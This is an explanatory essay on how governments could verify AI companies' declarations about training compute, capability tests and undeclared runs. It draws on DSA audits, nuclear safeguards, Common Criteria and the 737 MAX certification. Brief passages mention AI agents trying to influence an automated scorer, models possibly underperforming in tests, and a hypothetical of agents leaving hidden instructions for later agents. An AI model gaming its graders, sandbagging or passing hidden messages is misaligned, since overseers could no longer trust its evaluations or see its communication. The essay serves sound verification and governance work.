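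Software companies already undergo audits at the higher level of assurance under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Article 37 requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the act, such as handling complaints, protecting children and assessing the risks its service creates. The company must give the auditor all relevant data and publish the report.

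The act's detailed rules, quoted in *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), require "a reasonable level of assurance" for each conclusion. A "positive" conclusion means the auditor is reasonably assured that the company complied, and a "negative" one means the auditor is reasonably assured that it did not.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds. KPMG carries out some of these audits itself.

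| | 2024 reports | 2025 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | 19 | 23 |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |
| Conclusions on single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

In 2025, 19 of the 23 services received a negative overall opinion, although only 6% of the conclusions on single obligations were negative. Each company has dozens of obligations, and failing one or two seems to be enough for a negative overall opinion. Gjorgjiev (2026) counts the first round differently and finds at least one negative conclusion in every report except Wikipedia's. On both counts, auditors the companies had hired were willing to report failures.

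The percentages for individual obligations add up to 100, so they apparently leave out the conclusions that auditors withheld. In 2025, Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion because the European Commission was investigating them on so many points. The auditor of the online shop Zalando withheld some conclusions for lack of evidence.

Critics have objected most to auditors withholding conclusions because of Commission investigations. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) reports that the accounting firm EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook in the first round. EY explained that it could not obtain enough evidence for an opinion because the investigations might produce significant contrary evidence. Its industry group had advised members to take this approach. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, suspects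 that auditors also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them.

EY's argument has some basis in audit practice, since auditors should not give an opinion without enough evidence. But a regulator's suspicion is normally a reason to test more, and EY said that Facebook had cooperated fully. Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that allows auditors to skip provisions under investigation. Another firm, FTI Consulting, reached conclusions about the social network X, some of them negative, while the Commission was investigating it. If auditors of AI declarations followed EY's approach, they might withhold an opinion just when a government had begun to suspect the company.

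The audit criteria were also weak. EY's contract with Facebook's owner, Meta, excluded legal interpretation and left Meta to define ambiguous terms. Meta defined "timely" handling of complaints as within 72 hours, and Holznagel found no case in which EY rejected one of Meta's definitions. The equivalent for line (c) would be for an auditor to let company X define a training run and then check only that the company had applied its own definition.

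EY, KPMG and Deloitte also declined to give any assurance on the design and operation of the platforms' algorithms. EY said this was because algorithms may not always work as intended and can repeat their programmers' biases. Holznagel replies that these risks are a reason to examine the algorithms. According to Albert, auditors mostly checked whether platforms had a documented process for assessing risks, and seldom whether the assessments were right. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examines 19 audit reports and finds significant problems even in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency data.

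After FTI's critical report, X hired BDO, which belongs to the industry group and withheld its conclusions on the points under investigation. According to KPMG, X received no negative conclusion on any obligation in that second round, though the overall audit opinion was still negative because of the investigations. The act allows companies to change auditors, and X may have had other reasons for switching. But a company that can replace a strict auditor after one year has some influence over the next one.

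The third round of reports began to appear in late 2026. FTI rated the pornography site Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, and rejected the site's reasons for not checking every visitor's age (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). The audits will also cover an AI company, OpenAI, because the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Auditors will examine how OpenAI meets its duties to ChatGPT's users, but the act gives them no reason to check how much compute went into training the model.

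### Evidence for the compute figure

Officials could use documents and outside records to establish roughly how many chips company X used and for how long, but they depended on the company for utilisation, tokens and parameters. Direct evidence can fill most of these gaps in line (a).

Inspectors can start by visiting the data centre, counting the chips and comparing serial numbers with the manufacturer's records. They can leave cameras to show whether any chips are removed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also describes a way to check a chip's location remotely. A server sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,500 kilometres of the server. This would show which part of the world the chip is in without revealing the data centre's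 address.

Governments may develop some of these checks for other reasons. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines ways to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. It considers methods that would take about a year to put in place and notes that they could also help monitor international agreements. American officials, exporters or accredited auditors could carry out these methods.

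Power meters show when a company's chips were under heavy load and give a rough upper limit on the total computation they performed. A verifier who installs the meters can also compare the computation the company declares with the amount its equipment appears to have done.

Network monitoring gives a more detailed record. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange intermediate results, and a device called a network tap can copy this traffic. The traffic may contain the company's most valuable secrets, so a rival's inspectors can't simply read it. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes separating the recording from the analysis. The equipment computes a digital fingerprint of each record, a short code that would change if anyone altered the record. The company hands over the fingerprints but keeps the data. Later, the checker picks records at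 random, confirms that they match their fingerprints, and analyses them in a sealed facility with no outside connection.

In ordinary sampling, a company might prepare records once it knows which ones the auditor wants. Requiring the company to commit to all its records before the auditor chooses addresses this weakness. The recording devices still have to be trustworthy, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops a way to capture a cluster's traffic without a processor that both sides trust. The method produces raw evidence of compute use, so someone still has to work out whether the recorded traffic fits the declared run.

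One way to check a declared training run is to repeat part of it. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training. A checker can take one copy, train it on the same data with the same program, and see whether the result matches the next saved copy. The checker also learns the number of parameters and the number of tokens in that stretch of training, which can be used to calculate compute.

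Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so checkers would repeat only a sample. Suppose company X's run consists of 10,000 equal stretches, and the checker repeats 59 chosen at random. As with the log entries, this gives a 95% chance of finding an error if 5% of the stretches are false. The repeated work would take about 1.8 × 10^24 operations, or 0.6% of the run, and would occupy 1,000 chips for about 51 days. Repeated calculations may not give exactly the same results, so the checker also needs a rule for how large a difference to accept.

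The repeated work has to take place somewhere that company X trusts with its model and the rival trusts to report the right result. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls such a facility "a tall order". Cryptography may eventually reduce the need for one. Lawfare describes techniques that let one party run an agreed program on private data and prove to another that the result is correct, without showing the data.

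With hardware attestation, the chips themselves would log the programs they ran. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, this could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any technical method. But the security features of today's chips may not withstand an attack by a determined state, and some chips might have to be replaced. A separate secure processor fitted beside each chip could do part of the job on existing equipment.

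Employees are another source of evidence. Checkers can interview staff separately and compare their answers, and a protected reporting channel lets staff come forward without being asked. These methods require no new technology, but they work only if some people who know about a violation are willing to reveal it.

### Looking for undeclared runs

The usual method for line (c) is compute accounting. The company keeps a register of all its jobs, and the checker verifies as many as possible to show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

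In the earlier example, a hidden run of 10^26 operations would use just over 5% of the year's chip-hours on company X's 150,000 chips. If the checker could measure the company's total work only to within 10%, the run could go undetected even if every declared job were genuine. For a company with a million chips, the same run would use less than 1% of the year's chip-hours. Compute accounting therefore has to become more precise as companies grow, unless states also raise the limit.

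The checker also has to consider chips outside the inventory. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement methods, cites evidence that a hidden facility with the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips can be detected. At 40% utilisation, such a facility would need about 290 days for a run of 10^26 operations, so detection at that scale would be useful for line (c). But the 10,000-chip figure comes from a single analysis of public information. The survey also says that researchers have not studied active concealment enough, and it does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

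National intelligence agencies may have better information on hidden sites, though they rarely want to explain how they got it. Whistleblowers can reveal a facility that no inspector knew to visit. If nobody comes forward, the checker learns much less, because there may have been no secret run, or the staff may have been loyal or afraid. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report by Harack and colleagues, lists the "asymmetric burden of proof" for negative claims among the main challenges of verifying AI agreements.

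A realistic conclusion on line (c) would therefore have to state its limits. The checker might conclude that company X made no other run above 10^26 operations on its declared chips during the year, and add that searches for other facilities would probably have found any above a certain size. Only the first of these statements could be a positive opinion in the auditor's sense.

### When the methods could be ready

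Researchers broadly agree that verification methods that rely on people can be ready before those that rely on new technology. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, inspections and chip counts could begin immediately if governments allowed them. Most of the other methods it surveys would need years of research. The exception is one type of secure add-on processor. The November 2024 version estimated that, once somebody started the work, engineers could design and test this processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

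*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, sorts verification methods into six layers. One uses security features in the chips. Two use separate devices, either network taps or sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work. In principle, any fully developed layer could verify an agreement by itself, so a failure in one would not ruin the system. Baker and colleagues give no date for the technical layers, which they expect to remain open to circumvention until researchers make substantial progress. They note that many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested under pressure.

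Harack and colleagues are more optimistic. *Verification for International AI Governance* makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions but still finds that, with a serious effort, states could verify rules on AI in data centres "within a few years", and that they could verify some agreements using existing hardware. One of its schemes would require special verification devices in data centres and a jointly verified data centre for confidential calculations. Scher and Thiergart regard a similar facility as one of the main obstacles, so the two estimates differ partly over how quickly rival governments could build one together.

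The most recent of these assessments is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by American, Chinese and other researchers and published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November. It describes three complementary approaches, which are oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Audits and inspections are natural examples of oversight, cryptographic evidence of proof, and monitoring equipment in data centres of infrastructure. The paper says that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research, testing and discussion with officials and companies. Its summary sets no timetable.

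The clearest disagreement is over evidence from employees. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues agree that states could set them up quickly, but call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The disagreement matters a great deal in the near term, when a verification system would have to rely mainly on people.

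The suggestion that AAL-4 might be ready by late 2027 looks early given these estimates. It assumed that significant investment would begin soon after January 2026, and AAL-4 needs several of the technologies that Baker and colleagues list as unsolved. Developers also need to know which claims to prepare for. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo says that some of the tools it builds can check many rules while others work for only one, and asks governments and companies to say which claims matter most. Amodo has a commercial interest in the answer, but if a government waits for a treaty before choosing its claims, the equipment to check them may not exist.

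### Why test results remain uncertain

Line (b), on the dangerous-capability test, is difficult to verify even with full access to the model. The technical part, examining the right model without exposing the company's secrets or the testers' questions, is manageable. A secure area inside a chip can run only the program both sides have approved and keep the rest hidden. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this arrangement, though only on small systems not in commercial use.

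A checker could therefore give a positive conclusion that a particular version of the model failed a particular test. The rival mainly wants to know whether the model can do the dangerous task at all. One success would prove that it can, but any number of failures may only mean that the testers did not find the right approach.

Some of this uncertainty is due to chance. If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, testers who make 100 attempts will see no success about 90% of the time. They would need roughly 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing one. An attacker with enough computing power could make millions of attempts.

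More attempts help only if the testers are using the model well. Different instructions, better tools or extra training on the dangerous subject might raise the success rate from one in a thousand to one in ten, and nobody can try every combination. Testers should at least remove the model's safeguards, since they learn little about what it could do from a refusal to answer. They also can't assume that the model is performing as well as it can. The agents METR studied at OpenAI had made extensive efforts to influence how an automated scorer judged them.

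According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the science of evaluation is still at an early stage, so states may be unable to verify many important properties of a model even after they solve the security problems. Baker and colleagues add that a verified score below an agreed limit does not show whether the limit was a good measure of the danger. Determining that requires research into what the test predicts, and access to a company cannot replace that research.

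Test results also go out of date faster than compute figures. The number of operations used in Company X's training run won't change, but the company's engineers can give the finished model new tools or train it further, so a model that failed the test in March might pass it in June.

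## Why a rival may doubt another government's assurance

A government could gather all this evidence about company X, reach the right conclusion and still fail to convince a rival. The rival did not watch the inspection, and it knows that the inspectors' government has a stake in the result.

A government can have a large stake in the company whose declarations it vouches for. It taxes company X, may use its models in the armed forces and intelligence services, and probably wants it to stay ahead of foreign competitors. If company X secretly trains a model above an agreed limit, the government may benefit from the breach or may have ordered it. An official who discovers the training run then has a strong reason to keep quiet.

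In audit terms, the rival is the intended user of the declaration, and the declaring state is not independent of the company it vouches for. Accountants' ethics rules distinguish independence of mind (nothing sways the auditor's judgement) from independence in appearance (a reasonable and informed outsider would not suspect otherwise). A conscientious ministry might achieve independence of mind, but it can hardly appear independent to a rival government. Hiring a private firm helps a little, but a domestic firm still depends on the same government for its licence, and its staff must obey the same secrecy laws.

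Those laws also make it hard for the government to show its evidence. Company X's logs contain trade secrets, and officials may classify the test results of a model that the armed forces use. The rival then can't check the government's conclusion, and doesn't trust the government enough to accept it unchecked.

### Statements that cost nothing

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that cost nothing to make and that nobody can check. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much information such statements can carry. In their model, a better-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who interprets it in light of what the sender wants and then takes an action that affects them both.

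Suppose the rival knows only that company X's largest run used between 0 and 10 × 10^26 operations, and considers every value in that range equally likely. The rival wants an accurate estimate, but the declaring government wants the estimate to be 1 × 10^26 too low so that the rival feels less need to catch up. If the rival believed exact figures, a government whose true figure was 4 × 10^26 would declare 3 × 10^26. The rival would therefore add 1 × 10^26 to any declared figure, the government would subtract more to compensate, and the rival could no longer learn anything from exact figures.

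A vaguer statement can still be credible. Suppose the government says only whether the figure is below or above 7 × 10^26. The rival then takes the middle of the stated range as its estimate, which is 3.5 × 10^26 for "below" and 8.5 × 10^26 for "above". A government whose true figure is 8 × 10^26 would like the rival to believe 7 × 10^26. It does better by truthfully saying "above", because 8.5 × 10^26 is closer to 7 × 10^26 than 3.5 × 10^26 is. A government whose true figure is exactly 7 × 10^26 would like the rival to believe 6 × 10^26, which is halfway between the two estimates, so neither answer serves it better. If the dividing line were anywhere else, a government with a figure near the line would sometimes gain by lying.

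In this simple version of the model, each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the estimate and the one it wants. Let b be the understatement the government wants, as a share of the whole range. The number of categories it can credibly use is then the largest whole number N for which:

2 × N × (N − 1) × b < 1

| Understatement the government wants | b | Categories it can credibly use |
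|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × 10^26 | 0.01 | 7 |
| 0.5 × 10^26 | 0.05 | 3 |
| 1 × 10^26 | 0.1 | 2 |
| 2.5 × 10^26 or more | 0.25 or more | 1 |

With one category, the government would make the same statement whatever the truth was, so the rival would learn nothing. In general, cheap talk can convey more when the two sides' preferences are more similar. Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the original proof that equilibria of this kind exist, but confirmed the theorem and supplied a correct proof.

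The model covers a single exchange, whereas governments deal with each other for decades and may want to protect a reputation for honesty. A real rival also has to guess how far the declaring government's interests differ from its own, and may overestimate the difference. Interests also diverge more on some subjects than on others. If company X lost control of a dangerous model, both states would probably want to stop it, so a rival could reasonably believe a ministry's warning about the model even if it doubted the same ministry's compute figures.

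### What can make a declaration credible

A declaration is more credible when the government making it stands to lose something by lying. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, adds to Crawford and Sobel's model a second kind of message, which the sender loses something by misreporting. As that loss becomes small, the model comes close to pure cheap talk. Under an AI agreement, a state that lied could lose access to foreign chips. But a penalty deters lying only to the extent that somebody is likely to discover the lie. If the rival would catch one false declaration in ten, the penalty has to be worth more than ten times what the government gains by lying.

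A government can also disclose something it would prefer to keep private. Any government that opens a data centre to foreign inspectors risks losing trade secrets, but one that is cheating also risks being caught. The offer is persuasive because an honest government risks less by making it. A gesture that is equally expensive for honest and cheating governments, such as hosting a summit on AI safety, should not change the rival's mind.

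Records that nobody can forge would help even more. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which people can withhold information but can't lie, an approach that Grossman and Milgrom began in 1981. In such a model, if company X had tamper-proof records of its chip use and the government refused to show them, the rival would assume they revealed a breach. Governments with slightly better records would then disclose them to avoid that suspicion, and eventually only those with the worst records would stay silent. This reasoning is weaker for AI, because an honest government may also refuse in order to protect secrets.

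The rival can also check some things for itself. *Verification for International AI Governance* distinguishes unilateral verification, such as satellite images and intelligence work, from cooperative verification, in which a "Prover" tries to demonstrate compliance and a "Verifier" examines the evidence. It finds that unilateral methods can show a state's activities in broad terms, such as its investment in chips and power. They do not reliably reveal what the chips compute. Even so, a government has little reason to lie about how many large data centres it has if it knows the rival can count them.

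Other industries have combined these remedies in working systems for decades, and those systems show how far one government will rely on another's checks.

### Nuclear safeguards

States without nuclear weapons that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promise not to acquire any. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they do not divert uranium or plutonium from power stations and laboratories to weapons. Its agreements with these states follow a 1972 template, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153).

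Plant operators measure their nuclear material and report to a national accounting office. The state uses these records to report to the IAEA, whose inspectors then verify the state's reports. According to the IAEA, the committee that designed the agreements in 1970 wanted a national organisation in each state to lay the foundations for international safeguards as far as possible.

INFCIRC/153 specifies what the national system must contain. The state divides its sites into "material balance areas". In each area, staff measure what enters and leaves, take a physical inventory, and estimate how accurate their measurements are. If one plant reports sending 50 kilograms and another reports receiving 49, the state needs a procedure for investigating the difference.

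Suppose a plant begins the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 50. It should have 90 left. If the staff count only 88, the other 2 kilograms are "material unaccounted for". The IAEA has to state this amount for each area, with its limits of accuracy. If measurement errors could add up to 3 kilograms, a gap of 2 would not prove theft. It is also well below the 8 kilograms that, according to Bunn's *International Safeguards*, the agency treats as a "significant quantity" of plutonium. But at a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms a year and measures it to within 1%, errors could hide a loss of 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Compute accounting has the same weakness at companies with very large numbers of chips.

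The most useful IAEA rule for AI declarations governs how far inspectors can rely on a state's own system of accounting for nuclear material. The IAEA's verification must include "independent measurements and observations", so it can't simply accept the state's word. Its inspectors must also take "due account of the technical effectiveness of the State's system" and avoid repeating the state's work unnecessarily. When they decide how often to inspect a plant, they consider how independent its operators are from the national accounting system. Good accounts can therefore reduce the number of inspections a state faces but can't eliminate them.

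An international AI body could treat national checks in the same way. If a ministry had already done a good audit of company X's compute figure, the body could repeat a small part of the audit and rely on the rest. The audit would then be useful to the rival because someone outside the ministry had tested it.

INFCIRC/153 also addresses several fears that AI companies would share. Inspectors must protect commercial secrets and ask only for the information they need. If a state considers a plant's design especially sensitive, inspectors can examine the documents on the state's premises instead of taking copies. The state may object to a particular inspector, and the IAEA then proposes another. The IAEA can refer repeated refusals that impede inspections to its Board of Governors, on which member states sit.

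The board can report a matter to the United Nations Security Council without proof that material is missing. It is enough that the agency is "not able to verify" that the state has diverted nothing. The board must, however, consider how much assurance the inspections have provided and give the state a chance to supply more. A state therefore can't avoid consequences merely by withholding information from inspectors. Under an AI agreement with the same rule, company X's refusal to release its logs would become a problem for its government.

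The IAEA is not allowed to pass on what it learns, so other governments never see most of the evidence and have to trust the agency's conclusion. They have more reason to trust the agency than the inspected state, because the agency's staff come from many countries and answer to a board that includes the state's rivals.

For many years this system concentrated on material that states had declared, and it missed a clandestine nuclear weapons programme that Iraq ran while it had a full safeguards agreement in force. After that discovery and later events in North Korea, the IAEA concluded that effective verification must also look for undeclared material and activities. In 1997 its board approved an additional protocol that gives inspectors more legal authority, but only in states that accept it. Line (c) of the example declaration, on undeclared runs, has the same problem, because a neutral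 inspector who sees only the declared data centres can't rule out runs elsewhere.

AI accounting would also be harder to recheck than nuclear accounting. Inspectors who doubt last year's plutonium figure can weigh the stock again, but nobody can go back and count the operations that a company's chips performed in March. A neutral body would therefore need its recording equipment in place before the computation began.

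### Common Criteria certificates

Governments also vouch to each other for the security of commercial software and hardware. A developer that wants to sell a firewall to several governments can have a licensed laboratory evaluate it against an international standard, the Common Criteria. A national certification body supervises the laboratory and issues a certificate. Other governments accept the certificate under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), so the developer doesn't need a separate evaluation in each country.

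The current edition, Common Criteria (2022), defines seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, EAL1 to EAL7:

| Level | What the evaluators examine | Attacker they consider |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | The product as customers receive it, its manuals and publicly known weaknesses; they need no help from the developer | None specified in the summary |
| EAL2 | Also design information and the developer's test results, some of which they repeat | Basic |
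| EAL3 | Also more complete testing and the security of the developer's workplace | Basic |
| EAL4 | Also a detailed modular design and part of the implementation, such as source code | Slightly above basic |
| EAL5 | Also the whole implementation and more rigorous design descriptions | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Also a mathematical model of selected security policies | High |
| EAL7 | Also a formal description of the overall design; they repeat all of the developer's tests | High |

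The levels grade the depth of the examination. Evaluators have had a better chance of finding faults in an EAL4 product than in an EAL2 product, but the EAL4 product isn't necessarily safer. The standard describes EAL4 as the highest level that developers are likely to find affordable for an existing product line.

Under the original arrangement, which dates from 2000, the United States accepted foreign certificates only for EAL1 to EAL4, according to *Announcements*, a page from NIAP, the American certification scheme. In September 2012 the members' management committee proposed a lower limit, and its *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012) records that two nations objected. The members adopted the limit in a new arrangement that took effect in September 2014. According to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, by the German information security agency BSI,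 they now recognise certificates up to EAL2 and those based on a "collaborative protection profile", a detailed set of security requirements for one type of product that governments, vendors and laboratories write together.

The main official reason for the change was consistency. The American scheme argued that nobody could meet EAL4's general requirements in a repeatable way for every product, and that the level had become a "false label of assurance", as quoted in Owl Cyber Defense's *Common Criteria Evaluation Assurance Level and Data Diodes*. Laboratories can repeat a fixed test and compare the results. At higher levels, more depends on how well an evaluator understands the source code, which a foreign government usually can't see.

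In atsec's *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012), Gerald Krummeck, who headed a German evaluation laboratory, inferred that some nations had concluded they could not trust other nations' certificates at the levels they used to accept. Krummeck thought checklist evaluation was the wrong remedy, because every product is different and an evaluation that follows a checklist "has no value at all". Krummeck thought it would be better to license only laboratories with proven expertise and make them explain their verdicts. A commenter replied that laboratories could make tests repeatable by documenting their methods well enough for another organisation to carry them out.

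The same disagreement would arise over line (b), the dangerous-capability test. If two states agreed on a fixed list of tasks, either could repeat the test on company X's model and compare scores. Testers free to improvise would probably find more capabilities, but the rival would have to trust their skill.

The CCRA has some protection against careless national certification bodies. Before a government can begin issuing certificates, experts from other members follow an evaluation. Members also periodically assess each other's certification bodies. A government can instead join just as a consumer, accepting certificates without issuing any, as Cyprus did in August 2025 (Common Criteria, *News and Events*, 2025). An AI agreement could similarly let a state receive declarations before other members relied on its checks.

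These peer assessments leave gaps. *IEC 15408*, an encyclopedia entry, mentions the concern that no permanently staffed organisation monitors compliance. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) describes a card payment terminal that was advertised as Common Criteria evaluated. Criminals could steal PINs from it with a small hole in the case and a paper clip. The researchers couldn't find out which laboratory had evaluated the terminal, and were refused a copy of the certification report, although both should have been public.

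Even a competent certifier may have a conflict of interest. The copyright holders of the Common Criteria include the US National Security Agency and the signals intelligence agencies of Australia and Canada. Such agencies protect their own governments' computers but also break into foreign ones, so they may benefit from a flaw that an evaluation finds in an exported product. Kallberg (2012), in *The Common Criteria Meets Realpolitik*, counts the growing militarisation of cyberspace among the obstacles to making the Common Criteria a global standard. Several European governments agreed separately to accept one another's certificates at higher assurance levels. The cheap-talk model would predict roughly this, since governments with closer interests could rely on deeper judgements that they couldn't repeat.

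### The Boeing 737 MAX

For decades, aviation regulators mostly accepted each other's findings about new aircraft. The regulator in the manufacturer's home country led the certification, and others did much less work of their own. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX made foreign regulators reconsider how much they had relied on the home regulator's findings.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the first version of the aircraft in March 2017, as a modification of an older 737. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA lets some of a manufacturer's employees carry out certification work on its behalf. The manufacturer still pays these employees while they check whether its design meets the rules. The FAA can't employ enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, and the people who know the design best often work for the manufacturer.

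The new 737 MAX had a software function called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. One of the aircraft crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and another in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people, and investigators implicated MCAS in both.

The FAA then invited foreign authorities to examine how it had certified the flight controls. The review team had members from nine other authorities, including those of China and the European Union, and spent two weeks examining documents and data held by Boeing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes how MCAS changed from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system", and raises the question of whether poor communication helped the consequences go unnoticed. The team found that the FAA had followed its rule for modified aircraft, but that the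 process did not adequately address how multiple changes interact. It warned that an aircraft can comply with every regulation and still be unsafe.

The review also found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's proposals properly, according to *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), from the aviation news outlet AIN. Insurance Journal (2019) reports that the FAA had assigned too few specialists, and that the panel found signs of "undue pressures" on Boeing employees who held FAA authority. The panel found that Boeing had withheld key information from regulators and pilots, according to PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019).

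Investigators disagreed about what this meant for delegation. The review team took no position on whether the practice was desirable in general. A committee appointed by the US transportation secretary warned that radical changes could undermine a system with a remarkable safety record, as reported in FreightWaves' *Experts’ review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*. Democratic staff in Congress, by contrast, found "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020).

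Foreign regulators had in effect relied on Boeing's employees through the FAA. Patrick Ky, head of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), told the European Parliament in January 2021 that after an agreement between the EU and the United States took effect in 2011, his agency had become less and less involved in projects the FAA approved, according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021). EASA could lose confidence in the FAA's certificates without suspecting it of lying, because FAA officials had sincerely vouched for an aircraft they did not understand well enough. Foreign regulators' trust in those officials had only spread the error to other countries.

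EASA grounded the 737 Max on 12 March 2019, a day before the FAA. On 1 April it told the FAA that there would be "no delegation" of safety approval this time, according to BBC's *Europe will not accept US verdict on 737 Max safety*. Fox Business' *Europe will not rely on FAA decision about 737 Max safety* lists EASA's four conditions: EASA had to approve Boeing's design changes itself, EASA had to complete a broader independent review, investigators had to understand the crashes sufficiently, and crews had to be adequately trained.

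According to EASA (2020), about 20 experts worked on the aircraft for some 20 months, or about 33 person-years, and carried out their own flight tests and simulator sessions. No regulator could do this for everything. In AIN's *Ky Warns Max Crisis Could Alter FAA-EASA Relationship* (2019), Ky says that 800 staff could not examine every software analysis from every manufacturer, but that EASA must see and validate whatever is critical to safety. EASA was also not neutral, since it is the home regulator of Airbus, Boeing's main competitor.

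A government that let company X's engineers approve their own compute figure would take the same risk the FAA took. To avoid EASA's mistake, a rival would ask how the government checked and how many specialists it used. Like EASA after the crashes, the rival could accept routine information but insist on examining the few claims that matter most to its security.

### Allies, rivals and treaty bodies

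The United States and the EU are allies with a large trade in aircraft, and most CCRA members are on good terms with Washington. If even these governments limited or withdrew their trust in these cases, a state has little reason to accept a rival's certificate on a matter of national security.

The objection is largely right about certificates, though some members of these systems distrust each other. India and Pakistan both belong to the CCRA, in which India issues certificates and Pakistan only accepts them. China and Russia are not members. China worked with the FAA on the review of the 737 MAX, but its regulator approved the aircraft's return about a year after the FAA did.

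Nuclear safeguards are a closer parallel to the relationship between rivals. Iran's safeguards agreement, published by the IAEA, contains the same basic clause on a national system of accounting for nuclear material as the agreements of trusted states. Other governments can make some use of Iran's accounts without trusting Iran, if the IAEA has the access it needs to test them. This arrangement depends on a neutral body with inspectors, laboratories and treaty authority, and no such body exists for AI.

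A new body might also lack power over the states that matter most. INFCIRC/153 is for states without nuclear weapons, which must accept safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful activities. States that the treaty recognises as having nuclear weapons accept safeguards voluntarily. The UK government's agreement (2018), for instance, allows "exclusions for national security reasons". The United States and China, where companies train most of the leading AI models, are recognised nuclear-weapon states and may expect similar treatment. A national security exclusion would let a government keep inspectors out of a military data centre, the kind of site a rival would probably suspect first.

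Until a permanent body exists, rivals could copy the international review of the 737 MAX. The FAA set it up on 1 June 2019 and had its findings by 11 October. Foreign experts saw Boeing's records, and members could make recommendations without reaching a consensus, so the Chinese participants didn't have to adopt an American conclusion. Two governments could similarly invite each other's specialists to examine how each had checked a single figure declared by an AI company. The visiting government would still have to watch for limits on scope, because the FAA, as host, decided what the 737 MAX team would examine.

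A rival also has no reason to trust a recording device that only the declaring state has designed or inspected. Shih and colleagues consider how China and the United States could pursue research and development on verification that both trust. If engineers from both countries build and test a device together, each side can look for hidden functions before having to rely on its readings.

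## Which level a rival needs for which purpose

A rival that receives a declaration needs much less assurance for some decisions than for others. If it would act the same way whether or not line (a) were true, it gains nothing from checking that line more carefully. It should ask for the lowest level that could change its decision, because higher levels cost more, take longer and expose more of the company's secrets.

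A rival might use a declaration to learn about a danger both countries face, to avoid misreading an event, to decide whether to slow its own AI programme, or to confirm that the other state is keeping to a limit.

| Purpose | What the rival has to decide | Least level that could change the decision | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn about a shared risk | Whether to test its own models for the same problem | Pass-through reporting | The rival can repeat the test itself, and a false warning costs it little |
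| Avoid misreading an event | Whether to treat an incident as an attack | Pass-through reporting within hours, then documentary review | A slower check would come too late, and the rival can compare the details with its own records |
| Slow its own programme | How much speed to give up | Limited assurance for a small, reversible step; independently verified attestation for a large one | The rival could fall behind if the declaration is false |
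| Confirm compliance with a limit | Whether to keep to the limit itself | Independently verified attestation, by a checker the rival trusts | The rival needs to know about undeclared runs, and the declaring state may gain by hiding them |

### Warnings and explanations

Suppose company X's engineers discover that their AI agents leave hidden instructions for later agents. The company's government could forward the finding to a rival without checking it. The rival's engineers could then look for the same behaviour in their own models, and would soon know whether the warning was useful. If company X was mistaken, the rival's engineers would have wasted a few days. Both governments want to keep control of their AI systems, so even an unverified warning can be informative.

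A reassuring declaration needs more support. If the government reports that company X looked for hidden instructions and found none, the rival's engineers can't confirm this by testing their own models, and they may skip a test they would otherwise have run.

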